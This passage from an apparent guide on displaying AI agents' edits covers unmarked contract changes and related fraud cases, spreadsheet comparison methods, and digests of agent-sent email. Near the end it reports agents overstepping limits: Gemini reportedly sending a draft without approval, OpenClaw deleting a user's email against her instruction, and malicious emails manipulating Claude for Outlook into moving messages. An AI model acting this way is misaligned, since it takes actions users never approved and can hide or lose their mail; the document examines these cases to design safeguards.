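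### Signing without reading

The ethics opinions deal with lawyers' conduct. Courts decide whether the person who signed the altered contract is bound by it.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), a company dismissed one of its lawyers, John Hand, and offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up any claims against it. Hand prepared his own version, which kept his right to sue for age discrimination and breach of contract. According to a case brief by Abn Study Partner (2016), he used the same model of typewriter and kept the original's headings and number of paragraphs. The company's representative signed it, and Hand sued.

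Hand admitted making the changes deliberately and wanting to "turn the tables" on his employer. The court held that he had committed fraud by not telling the company about them, although he had made no openly false statement. It also upheld the lower court's reformation of the release, meaning that the lower court had rewritten it to match what the company thought it was signing. Hand's claims then failed.

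One judge agreed about the fraud but doubted that Michigan law allowed a court to hold Hand to the company's version. The alternative was to cancel the release and let the company recover its $38,000. Hand had never offered to return the money, so the judge accepted the result.

The substitution alleged in *Munoz v. PL Hotel Group, LLC* (California Court of Appeal, 2022) was less obvious. The buyer of a vacant hotel said that the sellers, who planned to stay as tenants, had circulated one lease several times and then presented a different one for signature. The rent was the same in both, but the new lease made the buyer responsible for repairs, renovations and most taxes. The buyer signed after a quick look. The court allowed the fraud claim to go ahead, though it was ruling on unproven allegations.

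The same opinion cites an earlier California case that is even closer to the manager's contract. The owner of some commercial properties alleged that, after he signed, the buyers secretly replaced a provision so that they could hold back the last $5 million for five years instead of one. That court also found the allegations sufficient for a fraud claim.

US courts generally hold people to what they sign, even if they have not read it. Knapp (2019) traces how this "duty to read" has persisted in American decisions. The rule discourages carelessness and stops people from escaping a bad bargain by claiming they never saw the terms.

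Earlier drafts of a New York lease amendment capped what the landlord would pay towards the tenant's renovations. The tenant deleted the cap from the final version without highlighting the deletion, and the landlord signed. The renovations cost the landlord nearly a year's rent, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Landlord Not Entitled to Reformation of a Lease* (2015). The court refused to reform the lease. It was willing to assume that a party might sometimes be entitled to expect new changes to be highlighted, but it held that a sophisticated landlord with its own lawyer couldn't rely on missing highlights in a four-page document, especially when the change was on the first page.

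A Delaware court reached a similar result, as the law firm Reed Smith reports in *Failure to read agreements proves fatal to fraudulent induce claim*. A company called Braga had seen a draft operating agreement and knew it was being revised, but signed the revised agreement without reading it. Nobody had told Braga that the revised agreement was the same as the draft.

The California court in the hotel case tried to reconcile the duty to read with the need to deter fraud by asking whether the signer's ignorance was excusable. The factors it considered included the signer's business experience, what the other side had said, whether the signer had good reason to trust it, how else the signer could have learned the terms, and whether there was a need to hurry. The court also quoted an older ruling that someone who tricks another person into signing without reading can't then complain of that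 person's negligence.

None of these four disputes was about a redline that marked some changes and omitted others. The reasoning in the California and Michigan cases should help a party who receives such a redline, because the sender has shown the reader where to look. The New York decision suggests that this argument may not be enough when the document is short and the reader is experienced. The cases come from different states, so they don't establish a single rule.

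### Sending a contract that an agent has edited

If the recipient knows that the agent has edited a document, marking only some of the edits can be worse than marking none. Birch would have a reason to compare a clean copy with the last draft, but a copy with the 18 new names marked and "60 days" unmarked looks as though somebody has already made that comparison. The unmarked change is the only one that affects when Birch gets paid.

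An agent can easily produce such a copy if it makes some edits while change tracking is off, and the manager can produce one by accepting some of the changes during an internal review. A document editor should therefore never present tracked changes as a complete redline without checking them against a comparison of the two texts. If the comparison finds an unmarked edit, the software can add the missing mark. If it can't make the comparison, it should warn the manager:

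> These marks may be incomplete. No earlier draft was available for comparison.

The choice of earlier draft matters too. Suppose the contract goes through three drafts in a week:

| Draft | Who has seen it | Payment term |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 3, sent on Monday | Both sides | 30 days |
| Draft 4, edited by the agent on Tuesday | The manager | 60 days |
| Draft 5, corrected by the manager on Wednesday | The manager, who is about to send it | 60 days |

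Comparing draft 5 with draft 4 shows only the manager's own corrections. "60 days" is in both, so it looks like settled text. The software needs to compare draft 5 with draft 3, the last version that both sides saw. The attachment to Monday's email is the best copy, since somebody may have edited the file on the manager's drive after the email was sent.

The comparison with draft 3 shows the changes Birch hasn't seen, but the manager still needs the before-and-after comparison to see what the agent did. When Birch returns the contract, the software should compare it with draft 5, even if Birch has included its own redline. In the hotel case, a comparison with the lease the parties had circulated would have exposed the new repair and tax terms before the buyer signed.

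Whoever sends the file should expect to answer for the agent's edits. Birch receives a contract from the manager's company and can't tell which words came from software. For lawyers, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) would make this responsibility more explicit. A proposed comment from June 2026 would require lawyers, as part of competence, to exercise professional judgment over AI's "inputs and outputs". Other proposed comments would require law firms to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies and require lawyers to supervise their assistants' use of AI. The proposals cover AI in general and don't set out a procedure for redlines.

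The manager isn't a lawyer, but fraud law still applies. The Sixth Circuit has explained that fraud in Michigan generally requires a false statement that the speaker knew was false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. A manager who honestly missed the agent's edit probably hasn't committed fraud. Writing "All changes are marked" without checking is riskier, so an agent that drafts the covering email should include that sentence only after a comparison confirms it.

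Even an honest mistake can lead to a dispute over the contract. If both sides signed believing the term was still 30 days, a court might correct the document, since Michigan law generally allows reformation for a mistake both parties share. But going to court would cost far more than catching the changed digit before the contract went out.

Once the manager discovers an unmarked change, the safest course is to tell the other side immediately, as Scenario B suggests. Clicking Undo isn't enough, because it restores "30 days" only in the manager's copy. Birch still has the draft with "60 days" and may sign it. The software should recognise that the file has left the company and offer to send a correction:

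> The contract you sent to Birch on Wednesday has an unmarked change in the payment term, from 30 days to 60. Do you want to send a corrected copy?

If the manager wants to keep the new term, they can propose it openly by sending a corrected, complete redline with "60 days" marked. If Birch has already signed, the manager should get legal advice before changing anything.

### How an agent differs from the other side

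The analogy with contract negotiation is limited because an agent works for its user, while Hand had a reason to hide his changes from Dayton-Hudson. When an agent's list omits "60 days", the cause is more likely a tracking setting or a failed comparison of the two versions. Professional discipline and the threat of a fraud claim can deter a lawyer from leaving out a change. They can't deter software, so the developer has to prevent the omission by making the comparison automatic.

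The duty to read also suits negotiation better than delegation. It is reasonable to expect a landlord with a lawyer to read four pages from a tenant whose interests differ from its own. The manager asked an agent to edit the contract partly to avoid rereading all 12 pages. The manager also has more reason to trust the agent's marks than the landlord had to trust the tenant's. A developer whose agent marks only some of its changes shouldn't expect users to find the rest by reading the whole contract.

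However, if the agent's software has saved the original contract, the manager has a record that people deceived in a negotiation often lack, and nobody has to prove in court what the contract used to say.

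## Showing edits to spreadsheets

Unlike a contract, a spreadsheet can change in places nobody edited. It recalculates after each edit, so typing one number can change thousands of results, some of them on sheets the agent never opened.

Suppose the manager's price workbook lists 400 products in rows 2 to 401, with the product number in column A, the supplier's cost in column B and the selling price in column C. The old price formula in row 2 was `=B2*1.2`, which adds a 20% markup. The supplier raises its prices by 5%, so the agent changes the formula to `=B2*1.05*1.2` and fills it down the column. In row 212, which lists a desk lamp with a cost of $24, the agent replaces the formula with 30.24, the same number the formula would have given.

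The simplest display colours every cell whose displayed value has changed. Here it would colour all 400 prices and every total and forecast that uses them. The lamp's price, the only one with a problem, would look the same as the others.

When the agent inserts a row, a program that compares the old and new spreadsheets cell by cell will mark products that nobody edited. If the agent adds a product at row 5, the 397 products from there down all move down one row. The program compares the old C5 with the new C5, the old C6 with the new C6, and so on, so it colours most of those products as changed.

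Typed-over formulas were a common problem before agents existed. Meerkerk (2019), in *Comparing Spreadsheets*, describes a study by Xu and colleagues of 47 spreadsheet templates from the energy company Enron and 490 workbooks based on them. People had introduced at least one error when using 79% of the templates, and the most common error was a missing formula.

### Inputs, formulas, results and structure

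A display can avoid these problems by separating four kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example | What the user needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Edited input | The lamp's cost changes from 24 to 42 | The product, with the old and new numbers |
| Edited formula | The price formula now adds 5% to the cost | What the formula did before, what it does now and which cells it fills |
| Result that moved | The sales forecast rises, though nobody edited it | The old and new results, and the edit that caused the difference |
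| Structural change | A new row, a deleted column or a renamed sheet | What the agent added, removed or moved, and whether the totals still cover everything |

The lamp's typed price belongs to two of these kinds, because a formula became an input, so it needs its own line.

Dou and colleagues measured these four kinds of change in successive versions of Enron's workbooks. Meerkerk reports that changes to typed values were about five times as common as changes to formulas (20.3% versus 4.2%). But 19% of formula cells changed, and in 16.9% of groups of related workbooks, a later version had more errors than the one before. Formula edits should come first in the list because they are fewer and each can affect many results.

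Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare, a separate program from Excel, already makes most of these distinctions. It has checkboxes for entered values, calculated values and formulas, as Guiding Tech's *How to Use Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare to Analyze Excel File Versions* explains. It shows the two workbooks side by side, colours the differences by kind and lists the details underneath. It also compares hidden sheets, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*.

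The program can also look for totals that somebody typed instead of calculating, and a similar check would find the lamp's price. However, Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare* says that only certain business editions of Office include it, so a manager in a small company may not have it. The manager also needs a copy of the old workbook. Wichita State University's *Excel* warns that users can't accept or reject differences in the program and must make any corrections in the workbook by hand.

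### Matching rows before comparing cells

Before the software compares cells, it has to work out which old row corresponds to which new one. It could treat each row as one word and look for the longest common subsequence, as it does with the words of a contract, which works when most rows are identical. In the price workbook, the price changed in every row, so this method would find no rows in common and report 400 deletions and 400 additions.

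SheetDiff, by Chambers, Erwig and Luckey (2010), was an early attempt to present the changes between two spreadsheets concisely. As Meerkerk describes it, the program finds the row and the column with the most differing cells. It then tries four edits on the old sheet: deleting that row, deleting that column, inserting the new sheet's version of the row, and inserting the new sheet's version of the column. It keeps the edit that leaves the fewest differences and repeats the process until the two sheets are similar enough. It then lists the remaining differences cell by cell.

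SheetDiff chooses the best edit at each step, which doesn't always produce the best list of edits. It can insert a row, delete it at the next step and never finish. A later method, RowColAlign, extends the longest common subsequence to rows and columns together and allows a few differences within a matched row. Its inventors tested both methods on large, heavily altered sheets. SheetDiff's error rates were between 52% and 96%, while RowColAlign made no errors.

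That test used randomly generated changes, and the researchers didn't consider formulas, so it is unclear how well RowColAlign would do on a real workbook. It also needs a lot of memory, since comparing two sheets of 10,000 rows requires a table of 100 million entries. In a sheet with only three columns, like the manager's, changing one price changes a third of the row, and software that matches rows only when the differences are small might still treat it as a new product.

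For a price list, it is safer to match rows by product number. Niederer, Stitz and colleagues (2017), in *TACO*, describe a table-comparison system that works this way. It combines the two tables into one that contains every row and column from either, and matches them by their identifiers. It then marks four types of change:

- **Structure:** an identifier occurs in only one of the tables, so someone added or removed a row or column.
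- **Content:** a cell has the same row and column identifiers in both tables but a different value.
- **Order:** a row or column has moved, apart from any shift that additions and removals caused.
- **Merge and split:** several rows became one, or one became several.

With this method, a new product at row 5 appears as one added row, and the other products stay matched. If the agent sorts the whole list by name, the display can show "400 products in a new order" without marking any price as changed.

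Matching rows by product number also reveals a more dangerous kind of sorting, in which the agent sorts only the cost column. The column still contains the same 400 numbers and has the same total, but most costs are now beside the wrong product. Matching shows hundreds of changed costs, and software could check whether the new column is just the old one in a different order. If so, it would tell the manager, "The costs were reordered, but the products were not."

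If a sheet has no column of unique identifiers, or if two products share a number, the software has to match rows by their similarity. It should tell the user when a match is uncertain.

Moves of smaller blocks are harder to detect. In 2019, Meerkerk tested ten comparison tools, including Spreadsheet Compare, and found that none reported moved cells. When a block of ten cells moved to another part of the sheet, the tools that compared individual cells reported ten deletions and ten additions. None reported newly hidden rows or columns either. Some of the tools may have improved since then.

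### One formula in 399 cells

After matching the rows, the software still has 400 edited price cells, and each formula looks different from the others. C2 contains `=B2*1.05*1.2` and C3 contains `=B3*1.05*1.2`. Both multiply the cost in the cell to the left by 1.05 and 1.2, but they use different cell addresses.

Excel has a second notation, R1C1, that can write each reference as a distance from the cell containing the formula. R stands for row and C for column, so `RC[-1]` means the same row, one column to the left. Both formulas and the other 397 become `=RC[-1]*1.05*1.2`, so the software can group them. The old formulas all become `=RC[-1]*1.2`, which makes the change identical in every row. The lamp's cell doesn't fit the group because it contains no formula.

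Jansen and colleagues used this notation in FormulaMatch, which looks for each distinct formula from the old workbook in the new one. One workbook in their case studies had about 100,000 formulas, according to Meerkerk. Moving a single cell in a workbook like that can change a thousand formulas.

Even with relative notation, inserting a row can make an untouched formula look edited. A total below the price column might be `=SUM(C2:C401)`. When the agent inserts a product at row 5, Excel changes the formula to `=SUM(C2:C402)`. The range is now one row longer in either notation, so the software could report an edit that the agent didn't make.

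The solution is to adjust the old formula for the inserted row, as Excel does, and then compare the result with the new formula. If they match, the formula changed only because the row was inserted. Spreadsheet Compare lists such changes separately under "SysGen Formulas", short for "system generated", according to Microsoft's *Office 2013 Spreadsheet Compare*. An office manager is unlikely to know what that label means, so the display could show "Excel adjusted 12 formulas for the new row" and keep the line collapsed.

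A structural change can also leave a formula untouched when it should have changed. If the agent adds a product in row 402, just below the range a total adds up, the total may not include it. The software can check for new rows just outside a formula's range and show a line such as "The total leaves out the new product in row 402."

A typed number has no formula to show how it was calculated. If the 400 prices were typed in and the agent raised each one by 5%, the software would have only a list of 400 separate edits. Frictionless Data's *Tabular Diff Format*, a standard way of recording table differences, can't express a systematic change such as capitalising every name. The software would have to test simple rules itself, for example by dividing each new price by the old one and checking whether the result is always the same.

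A tool can sometimes work out the rule behind an edit from other cells in the table. *Revealing the Semantics of Data Wrangling Scripts With COMANTICS* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which all the deleted rows had missing values and none of the remaining rows did. "37 products deleted, all without a price" is more useful to a manager than "37 rows deleted".

### Checking a formula without reading it

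Grouping gives the manager one formula to check, but many office workers can't easily judge even one. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a tool by Ferdowsi and colleagues that breaks a generated calculation into helper columns, each with an intermediate result and a plain-language description. In the example, a program creates an abbreviation from a person's first, middle and last names, and one helper column shows the first two initials together. The user can see at which step the result goes wrong.

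For the price formula, the first helper column would show the supplier's new cost and the second would add the markup:

| Product | Old cost | New cost (up 5%) | Price (with 20% markup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | $24.00 | $25.20 | $30.24 |
| Product with no cost | Blank | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The second row is there because ColDeco also picks out a small set of rows that show interesting cases, so that the user doesn't have to look through the whole table. It is much easier to notice a price of zero among five prices than among 400.

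The software should show the helper columns in a panel or a temporary copy, because leaving them in the workbook would be a structural change that the manager didn't ask for.

### Results that moved

The agent's 400 edits could affect hundreds of other cells. The software can find these by following every formula that refers to an edited cell, then every formula that refers to those. It needs to show only the most important results and keep the rest of the list collapsed.

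The software can reasonably show the results at the end of each chain of formulas, meaning cells that no other formula uses, because these are often the figures people read. It can sort them by the size of the change, but it should keep dollars separate from quantities and percentages, because a change of 900 boxes isn't comparable with a change of $900. Any cell that now shows an error should come first.

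The display for the price workbook could then look like this:

> **The price formula changed in 399 rows.** It now adds 5% to the supplier's cost before the 20% markup. **The exception is the desk lamp in row 212,** where a typed price of $30.24 replaced the formula. That price matches the formula's result today but won't follow future cost changes. [Restore formula] The totals that changed most were stock value, from $412,000 to $432,600; the sales forecast, from $186,000 to $195,300; and open quotes, from $58,000 to $60,900.

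The software can work out the second line without a language model. It puts the formula from the neighbouring rows into the lamp's row on a temporary copy and compares the result with 30.24. It can also search the workbook for the source of the number. *Data Clone Detection and Visualization*, by Hermans, Sedee and colleagues, describes a way to find formula results that somebody has copied elsewhere as plain values. If the agent copied the price from another sheet, the line could link to the original.

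All three totals rose by exactly 5%, as the manager would expect. If the agent had typed 302.40 by mistake and the company had 100 lamps in stock, the stock value would have risen by 11.6% instead. When one total changes by a different percentage from the others, there is good reason to look for a wrong number.

The totals can't replace the comparison of formulas, however. The lamp's typed price is correct today, so it doesn't change any total. The third total shows the opposite case, where every formula works, but if those quotes have already gone to customers, the manager probably doesn't want them to rise.

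When many results change, the user needs to see the cause as well as the changes. In one of TACO's examples, researchers removed one patient from a table of cancer data, and every remaining value changed slightly. The display showed both changes, but the analyst had to read the processing scripts to learn that any removal rescaled the whole table. A workbook contains its own formulas, so clicking "stock value" could take the user straight to the new price formula.

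Some results change even when nobody edits the workbook. A formula that uses today's date can give a different result tomorrow, and so can one that uses imported exchange rates. The software should recalculate the old and new workbooks with the same date and imported data before comparing them.

### Excel's Show Changes pane

Excel keeps its own list of edits, which the user opens from the Review tab. Each entry shows who made the change, when, in which cells, and the previous value, with the latest edits at the top. Edits to a whole range appear together on one card, and "See changes" opens the details. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* says the list covers the past 365 days. The limit was 60 days when Bhat introduced the feature in *Collaborate with confidence with Show Changes in Excel web*.

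The pane handles inserted rows well. It follows each cell's history even when the cell moves, according to Strategic Finance's *Excel Show Changes Debuts*. Excel's older Track Changes feature didn't let people insert rows while it was on.

Show Changes also leaves out recalculated results. In an example from MrExcel's *Excel 2024*, a person types a new value in B5 and many formulas recalculate, but the log contains only the change to B5. This keeps the list short, but the manager won't find the higher sales forecast there.

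Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* describes several other gaps, which could matter more when an agent does the editing.

| Gap | What the manager could miss |
|---|---|
| The pane doesn't show formatting, charts or PivotTables, which are Excel's summary tables | The agent makes a chart leave out half the products |
| It doesn't show hidden or filtered cells | The agent hides 29 rows |
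| It may lack the previous value when code or an add-in made the edit | The entry for the lamp shows 30.24 but not the formula it replaced |
| It may be empty after somebody uploads, replaces or saves a copy of the file | The agent edits a copy and uploads it, and the pane lists nothing |

The third gap is likely to affect some agents, because PISTA, the tool that Sabouri and colleagues tested, and similar tools run as Excel add-ins. The fourth is worse, because the empty pane looks the same as it would if nobody had edited the workbook. Edits from an older version of Excel can also clear the pane, and anyone who opens the workbook in Excel for the web can choose to reset the pane for everybody. A developer whose agent replaces files should save the old workbook and compare it with the new one instead of relying on the pane.

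Asking Copilot about the workbook's history doesn't fill these gaps. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* says Copilot reports only changes available in that history.

### Marking changes without altering the workbook

An agent can mark its edits in four places, and three of them may change the file.

| Place | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Colour in the cells | The user sees where the edits are | It can replace colours that already have a meaning |
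| Comments on the cells | The old value is beside the new one | Hundreds of comments are unreadable, and anyone who receives the workbook may see them |
| A list beside the sheet | One line can cover 399 cells, and the file stays the same | The user has to move between the list and the cells |
| A separate change sheet | The user can sort, print and keep it | If it is in the workbook, it goes wherever the workbook goes |

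Marking edits with colour does the most harm when people already use colour to record something. If the manager marks discontinued products in yellow and the agent marks its edits in yellow, nobody can tell the edited rows from the discontinued products. Removing the agent's colour may also remove the manager's. Show Changes won't help restore the manager's colour, because the pane doesn't include formatting.

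A change sheet could expose information. In the manager's case, anyone with the link can open the workbook, so a sheet of old and new costs would show customers the company's markup. Another program that reads the workbook might also process the new sheet as data. Spreadsheet Compare avoids both problems by exporting its list to a separate Excel file.

Chambers and colleagues criticised tools that colour two copies of a spreadsheet, because users have to switch between them and rely on memory. They preferred to show the changes in context on one sheet. Niederer and colleagues added that neither lists nor highlighting works well for tables with hundreds or thousands of rows. Their tool, TACO, therefore starts with a summary of how much changed, then shows roughly where, and loads individual cells only when the user asks for them.

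They didn't formally test TACO with users, arguing that a comparison would only confirm the obvious limits of other tools. Their data analysts were also used to dense charts, which an office manager would probably struggle to read. But the order is easy to adapt. The manager first sees the short list, then clicks the exception to jump to the lamp's row, where the old formula appears beside the typed number.

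The software can still colour the cells without altering the file. It can draw the colour over the sheet, as a spellchecker draws its wavy lines, only while the list is open. The colours should differ from those already on the sheet, and each should have a label or symbol, because some users can't distinguish red from green.

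## Showing messages sent and mail moved on the user's behalf

The manager can still restore the desk lamp's formula, but the misdirected email has already been delivered. Some mail programs can recall a message, but generally only within one organisation, and even then it may be too late. The email has no earlier version to compare it with, so the manager needs to know who received it, whose name it was sent under, which files were attached and what promises it contained.

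Archiving, labelling and moving mail are easier to undo because the message stays in the mailbox. Deleted mail usually stays there too, until the mail service empties the trash folder. If the display combined all the changes as "86 mailbox actions", the manager could overlook the 30 emails that nobody can take back. The display should list sent messages separately, before the other actions.

### What goes in a sent digest

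A sent digest lists the messages an agent sent for the user, with their recipients and content. Each message or group of similar messages gets one line, and clicking the line opens the full text.

| Line in the digest | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Price update sent to Tom Reid at Northgate. You have never written to him. | New outside recipient |
| Told Lena at Harbour Café: "We will replace the damaged chairs by Friday." | Commitment |
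| Price update sent to 29 customers: "The new prices apply from 1 November." | Money |
| Delivery form sent to Birch Supplies, with 2 pages attached. | Attachment |
| Nine short replies sent to colleagues, such as "Thanks, received." | Routine |

A message that makes a promise and has an attachment appears once, among the promises. New outside recipients come first because a mistake there gives information to someone who may have no right to it. Software can find them by checking whether the mailbox has earlier messages to or from the same address. This check will also flag legitimate new contacts, so the line reads "You have never written to him" and the manager decides whether that is a problem.

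Promises are harder to find. Software can search for dates, amounts and words such as "will" and "guarantee", and a language model can look for promises that don't contain them. The line shown to the user should quote the sentence from the message, because a paraphrase such as "Confirmed the delivery date" could describe both "We'll try to deliver by Friday" and "We guarantee delivery by Friday".

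An attachment's name may not be enough either. If the agent attached the price workbook instead of a PDF price list, customers could see the supplier's costs and work out the company's markup. The line should then read "Prices.xlsx attached, including the supplier's costs".

A link to a file is safer than an attached copy if only the named recipients can open it, because the manager can still revoke access for someone who was sent the link by mistake. The agent in the example let anyone with the link open the workbook, which loses that advantage.

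### The wrong recipient among 30

A program that groups messages by their text would put all 30 price updates together, so it has to compare the recipients as well.

First, the software ignores the parts that should vary, such as the greeting and the company name, and groups the messages that are otherwise identical. It then looks up each address and compares the group with the list of customers who buy from this supplier. It should check for customers who are missing as well as for recipients who don't belong:

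> Price update sent to 29 of the 30 customers who buy from this supplier. **Tom Reid at Northgate got the same message but isn't one of them.** Carver Hotels, whose buyer is Tom Reed, got nothing. [Write to both]

The agent probably picked the wrong Tom from the address book, so the prices went to a stranger instead of the customer. A list of sent messages alone would show that the stranger got them, but not that the customer is missing them. The button is labeled "Write to both" rather than "Undo" because the software can't unsend an email.

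This check fails if the wrong recipient is also a customer. For example, if each email contains an individual discount and the agent swaps two customers' discounts, both addresses are still on the list. To catch the error, the software has to compare each email's contents with the recipient's customer record.

| Sent to | Greeting | Discount in the email | Discount on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| lena@harbourcafe.example | Dear Lena | 5% | 5% |
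| omar@millhouse.example | Dear Omar | 12% | 3% |
| ruth@oldmill.example | Dear Ruth | 3% | 12% |

The manager doesn't need to see matching rows unless they open the group. The software should check the emails against the customer records as they were before the job, because the agent edited all 300 records and a mistake in one would make a wrong email look right.

### Before or after sending

The manager would ideally see the misdirected email before it went out. There are four times at which the software could show it.

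| Timing | If the user does nothing | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Held draft | The message never goes out | Mailings, promises, money and new recipients |
| Delayed sending | The message goes out when the delay ends | Routine replies to outside contacts |
| Immediate notice | The message has already gone | Mistakes that get worse by the hour |
| Daily digest | The message went hours ago | Short replies to colleagues |

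Delayed sending works like Gmail's "Undo Send" button, which holds a message for up to 30 seconds. That is long enough for someone who notices a mistake just after clicking Send, but not for a user who doesn't know the agent has written a message. An agent's delay needs to last an hour or more, and the digest should arrive when the delay starts. If the recipient writes again during the delay, the software should keep holding the agent's reply, because it may no longer make sense.

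By the earlier rule for deciding when to ask, a delay is enough for some messages but not for others. If a delay gives the manager a 50% chance of catching the misdirected price list, which would cost $500, the average loss is still $250, far more than the $2 cost of checking the recipients beforehand. For a clumsy routine reply, the same delay cuts the average loss from $20 to $10, well below the $50 it would cost to catch one by asking about every reply.

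Holding a draft for the manager delays the customer's answer, so the software should show how long each draft has been waiting, for example "3 replies have waited since yesterday."

A mailing can also stop halfway. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* tells users to check Outlook before repeating an interrupted send, because the email may have gone out despite an error message. If the connection failed during the manager's mailing, an agent that restarted it could email some customers twice. The digest should list the outcomes separately, as in "17 sent, 12 not sent, 1 unclear." The software can often resolve the unclear case by searching the Sent folder.

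### How current products ask

Claude for Outlook, an add-in from Anthropic, writes a reply in Outlook's compose window and leaves it there for the user to send. Anthropic says the add-in never requests the permission it would need to send mail. This protects the user better than instructing the model not to send mail, because the add-in couldn't send a message even if the model misunderstood the request.

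That protection covers only the add-in. Users can also link Claude to other services through connectors, some of which can send messages. Claude asks for permission before each connector action unless the user has chosen "Always allow", and it asks every time before sending mail through the Microsoft 365 connector. A user who knows that the add-in can't send messages could easily assume that no connector can either.

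Claude also warns the user before adding someone who wasn't on an email thread. This helps with replies, but the manager is sending new messages, which have no thread to compare against. Claude for Outlook doesn't check a message when the user clicks Send, and Anthropic advises users to review the recipient list themselves. If the add-in drafted the 30 price updates, the manager would have to check the address in each draft separately, without a list that would make the wrong one stand out.

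Microsoft's Copilot can write in Outlook's compose window too. Vargas's *Copilot in Outlook* (2026) announced that people could also draft and send an email without leaving Copilot Chat, starting with Microsoft's early-access programme. The user can edit the text, change the recipients, send the message or open it in Outlook, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*. On phones, Copilot shows a draft that the user opens in Outlook to edit and send, according to Microsoft's *MC1462472* (2026).

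Copilot can also answer meeting invitations under standing instructions. One of Vargas's examples is an instruction to decline every meeting with "office hours" in its title. Each reply tells the organiser that the user isn't coming, though people may not think of this as sending mail. If a customer chose that title for a meeting about a large order, the manager would want to know. These replies belong in the digest, with a line such as "Declined 4 meetings, including one with a customer".

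TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a dialog in which ChatGPT explained what it was about to do and offered "Allow" and "Deny". The exact email was behind a "Details" button. The reporter clicked it, but many people approve prompts without reading them, so the recipient and any attachments should be visible without a click. ChatGPT couldn't send attachments at the time of the test.

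The user's settings affect how often the dialog appears. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes options that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". It lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review, and ChatGPT doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need it. Users can't easily predict from this description whether ChatGPT will ask before sending a particular email, so they need the digest even if they expect it to ask.

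The Gemini panel in Gmail drafts emails and suggests replies, but Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* doesn't list sending among the panel's functions. Google also offers Gemini Agent, an experimental tool for some paying users in the US. It is designed to ask before sending communications, and it shows a list of tasks with buttons to confirm or decline each one, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*.

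That list also has a "Confirm all" button, which would save the manager 29 clicks but approve the wrong recipient along with the others. A better button would be labeled "Send to the 29 customers on the list" and leave the last email for a separate decision. Google also warns that users may not be able to stop a scheduled task that runs while they are offline.

Users should always give approval by clicking a specific button. Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission?* describes a complaint from a user who asked Gemini for a draft, then typed "copy paste format" to ask for plain text. Gemini reportedly took this as permission to send the email. This account is from a software vendor's blog and nobody seems to have verified it, but such a misunderstanding is plausible when the same text box accepts both editing requests and approvals.

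### AgentClick's review screen

AgentClick, a tool by Zhuang and colleagues, shows more than a small approval dialog does. It puts the inbox, the full message and the draft reply on one screen, so the user can check what the other person asked while editing the reply.

Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated the email screen twice. In one demonstration, an agent wrote a formal reply, and the user asked for a lighter style with emoji. The agent used that style in its next reply without a reminder. In the other, the user opened a draft on a phone, changed a paragraph and confirmed it, and the agent sent the email from a server. Phone access could shorten the long waits for drafts held while the manager is in meetings.

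The remembered style could also cause mistakes. A manager who asks for emoji in a note to a colleague probably doesn't want them in a reply to a customer's complaint. The next draft should show a notice such as "Lighter style, from your edit on Tuesday", with a button to remove the style.

The screen's main controls work on paragraphs, so it is better suited to checking wording than to checking the manager's mailing, where the email was misdirected but every paragraph is correct.

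### The name the recipient sees

Recipients usually can't tell when an agent has sent mail from the user's own account. Mail sent with ChatGPT appears in the Sent folder like any other email, according to iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature*. EasyTweaks' *How to draft and send emails from Copilot Chat?* says that recipients of Copilot's messages see the user's usual address. Both articles come from small how-to sites, but their descriptions fit the way email works. A message includes the account's address but nothing about who wrote the text, unless the sending software adds it.

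Email can show that one person sent a message for another. A message has a "From" field for its author and can have a separate "Sender" field for whoever transmitted it, such as an assistant who sends mail for a director. If the two differ, Outlook can show the recipient "Sam Lee on behalf of Dana Reyes".

This also happens with shared mailboxes. Suppose the manager has access to orders@example.com and asks ChatGPT to send a message from it. OpenAI says the mailbox's permissions determine whether the message is sent as that mailbox or on its behalf. The recipient sees either "orders@example.com" or the manager's name "on behalf of" that address. ChatGPT isn't named in either case, because the sender field identifies accounts and the agent is using the manager's.

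An agent with its own mailbox could use the Sender field properly, and customers would see "Purchasing agent on behalf of" and the manager's name. But some mail programs hide the sender's details, and customers may not realise that "Purchasing agent" is software. A sentence at the end of the email, such as "An AI agent sent this message for me", is clearer. It also gives a recipient like Tom Reid a reason to report the message as a mistake.

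The agent should add a label such as "Sent by agent" to every message it sends from the manager's own mailbox. The manager can then find those messages months later without remembering who wrote which. The digest should also show the sender name recipients saw, because if the agent replies from the manager's personal address instead of the shared one, the customer's answer could go to the wrong inbox.

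### Mail that the agent moves or deletes

Copilot can archive, delete, move and flag mail, or mark it as junk. According to Microsoft, it shows a confirmation card only if an action affects more than five emails. This can catch large accidents, but because the card depends on the number of emails and not their content, Copilot could delete the only email with a signed contract without showing it.

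For reversible work, a short report is usually enough, provided that it picks out the messages the user might miss:

> 212 newsletters archived. 41 messages deleted; you can restore them until 6 November. **Three archived messages are from customers and you haven't read them.**

The date matters because deleted mail can't be restored after the mail service empties the folder. The unread messages matter sooner because the manager won't know to look for an archived complaint, even though they could restore it at any time, and the customer gets no answer.

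Anthropic's *Use Claude for Outlook*, written while the add-in was in beta, says the company's tests found cases in which malicious emails could manipulate Claude. If the user let Claude act without review, it could archive or move messages the user hadn't mentioned. A thief could use this to hide a bank's warning from the user. The report should therefore name the senders of unread messages instead of only counting them.

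In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation to make room, which is called compaction, and Yue said her instruction was lost when this happened.

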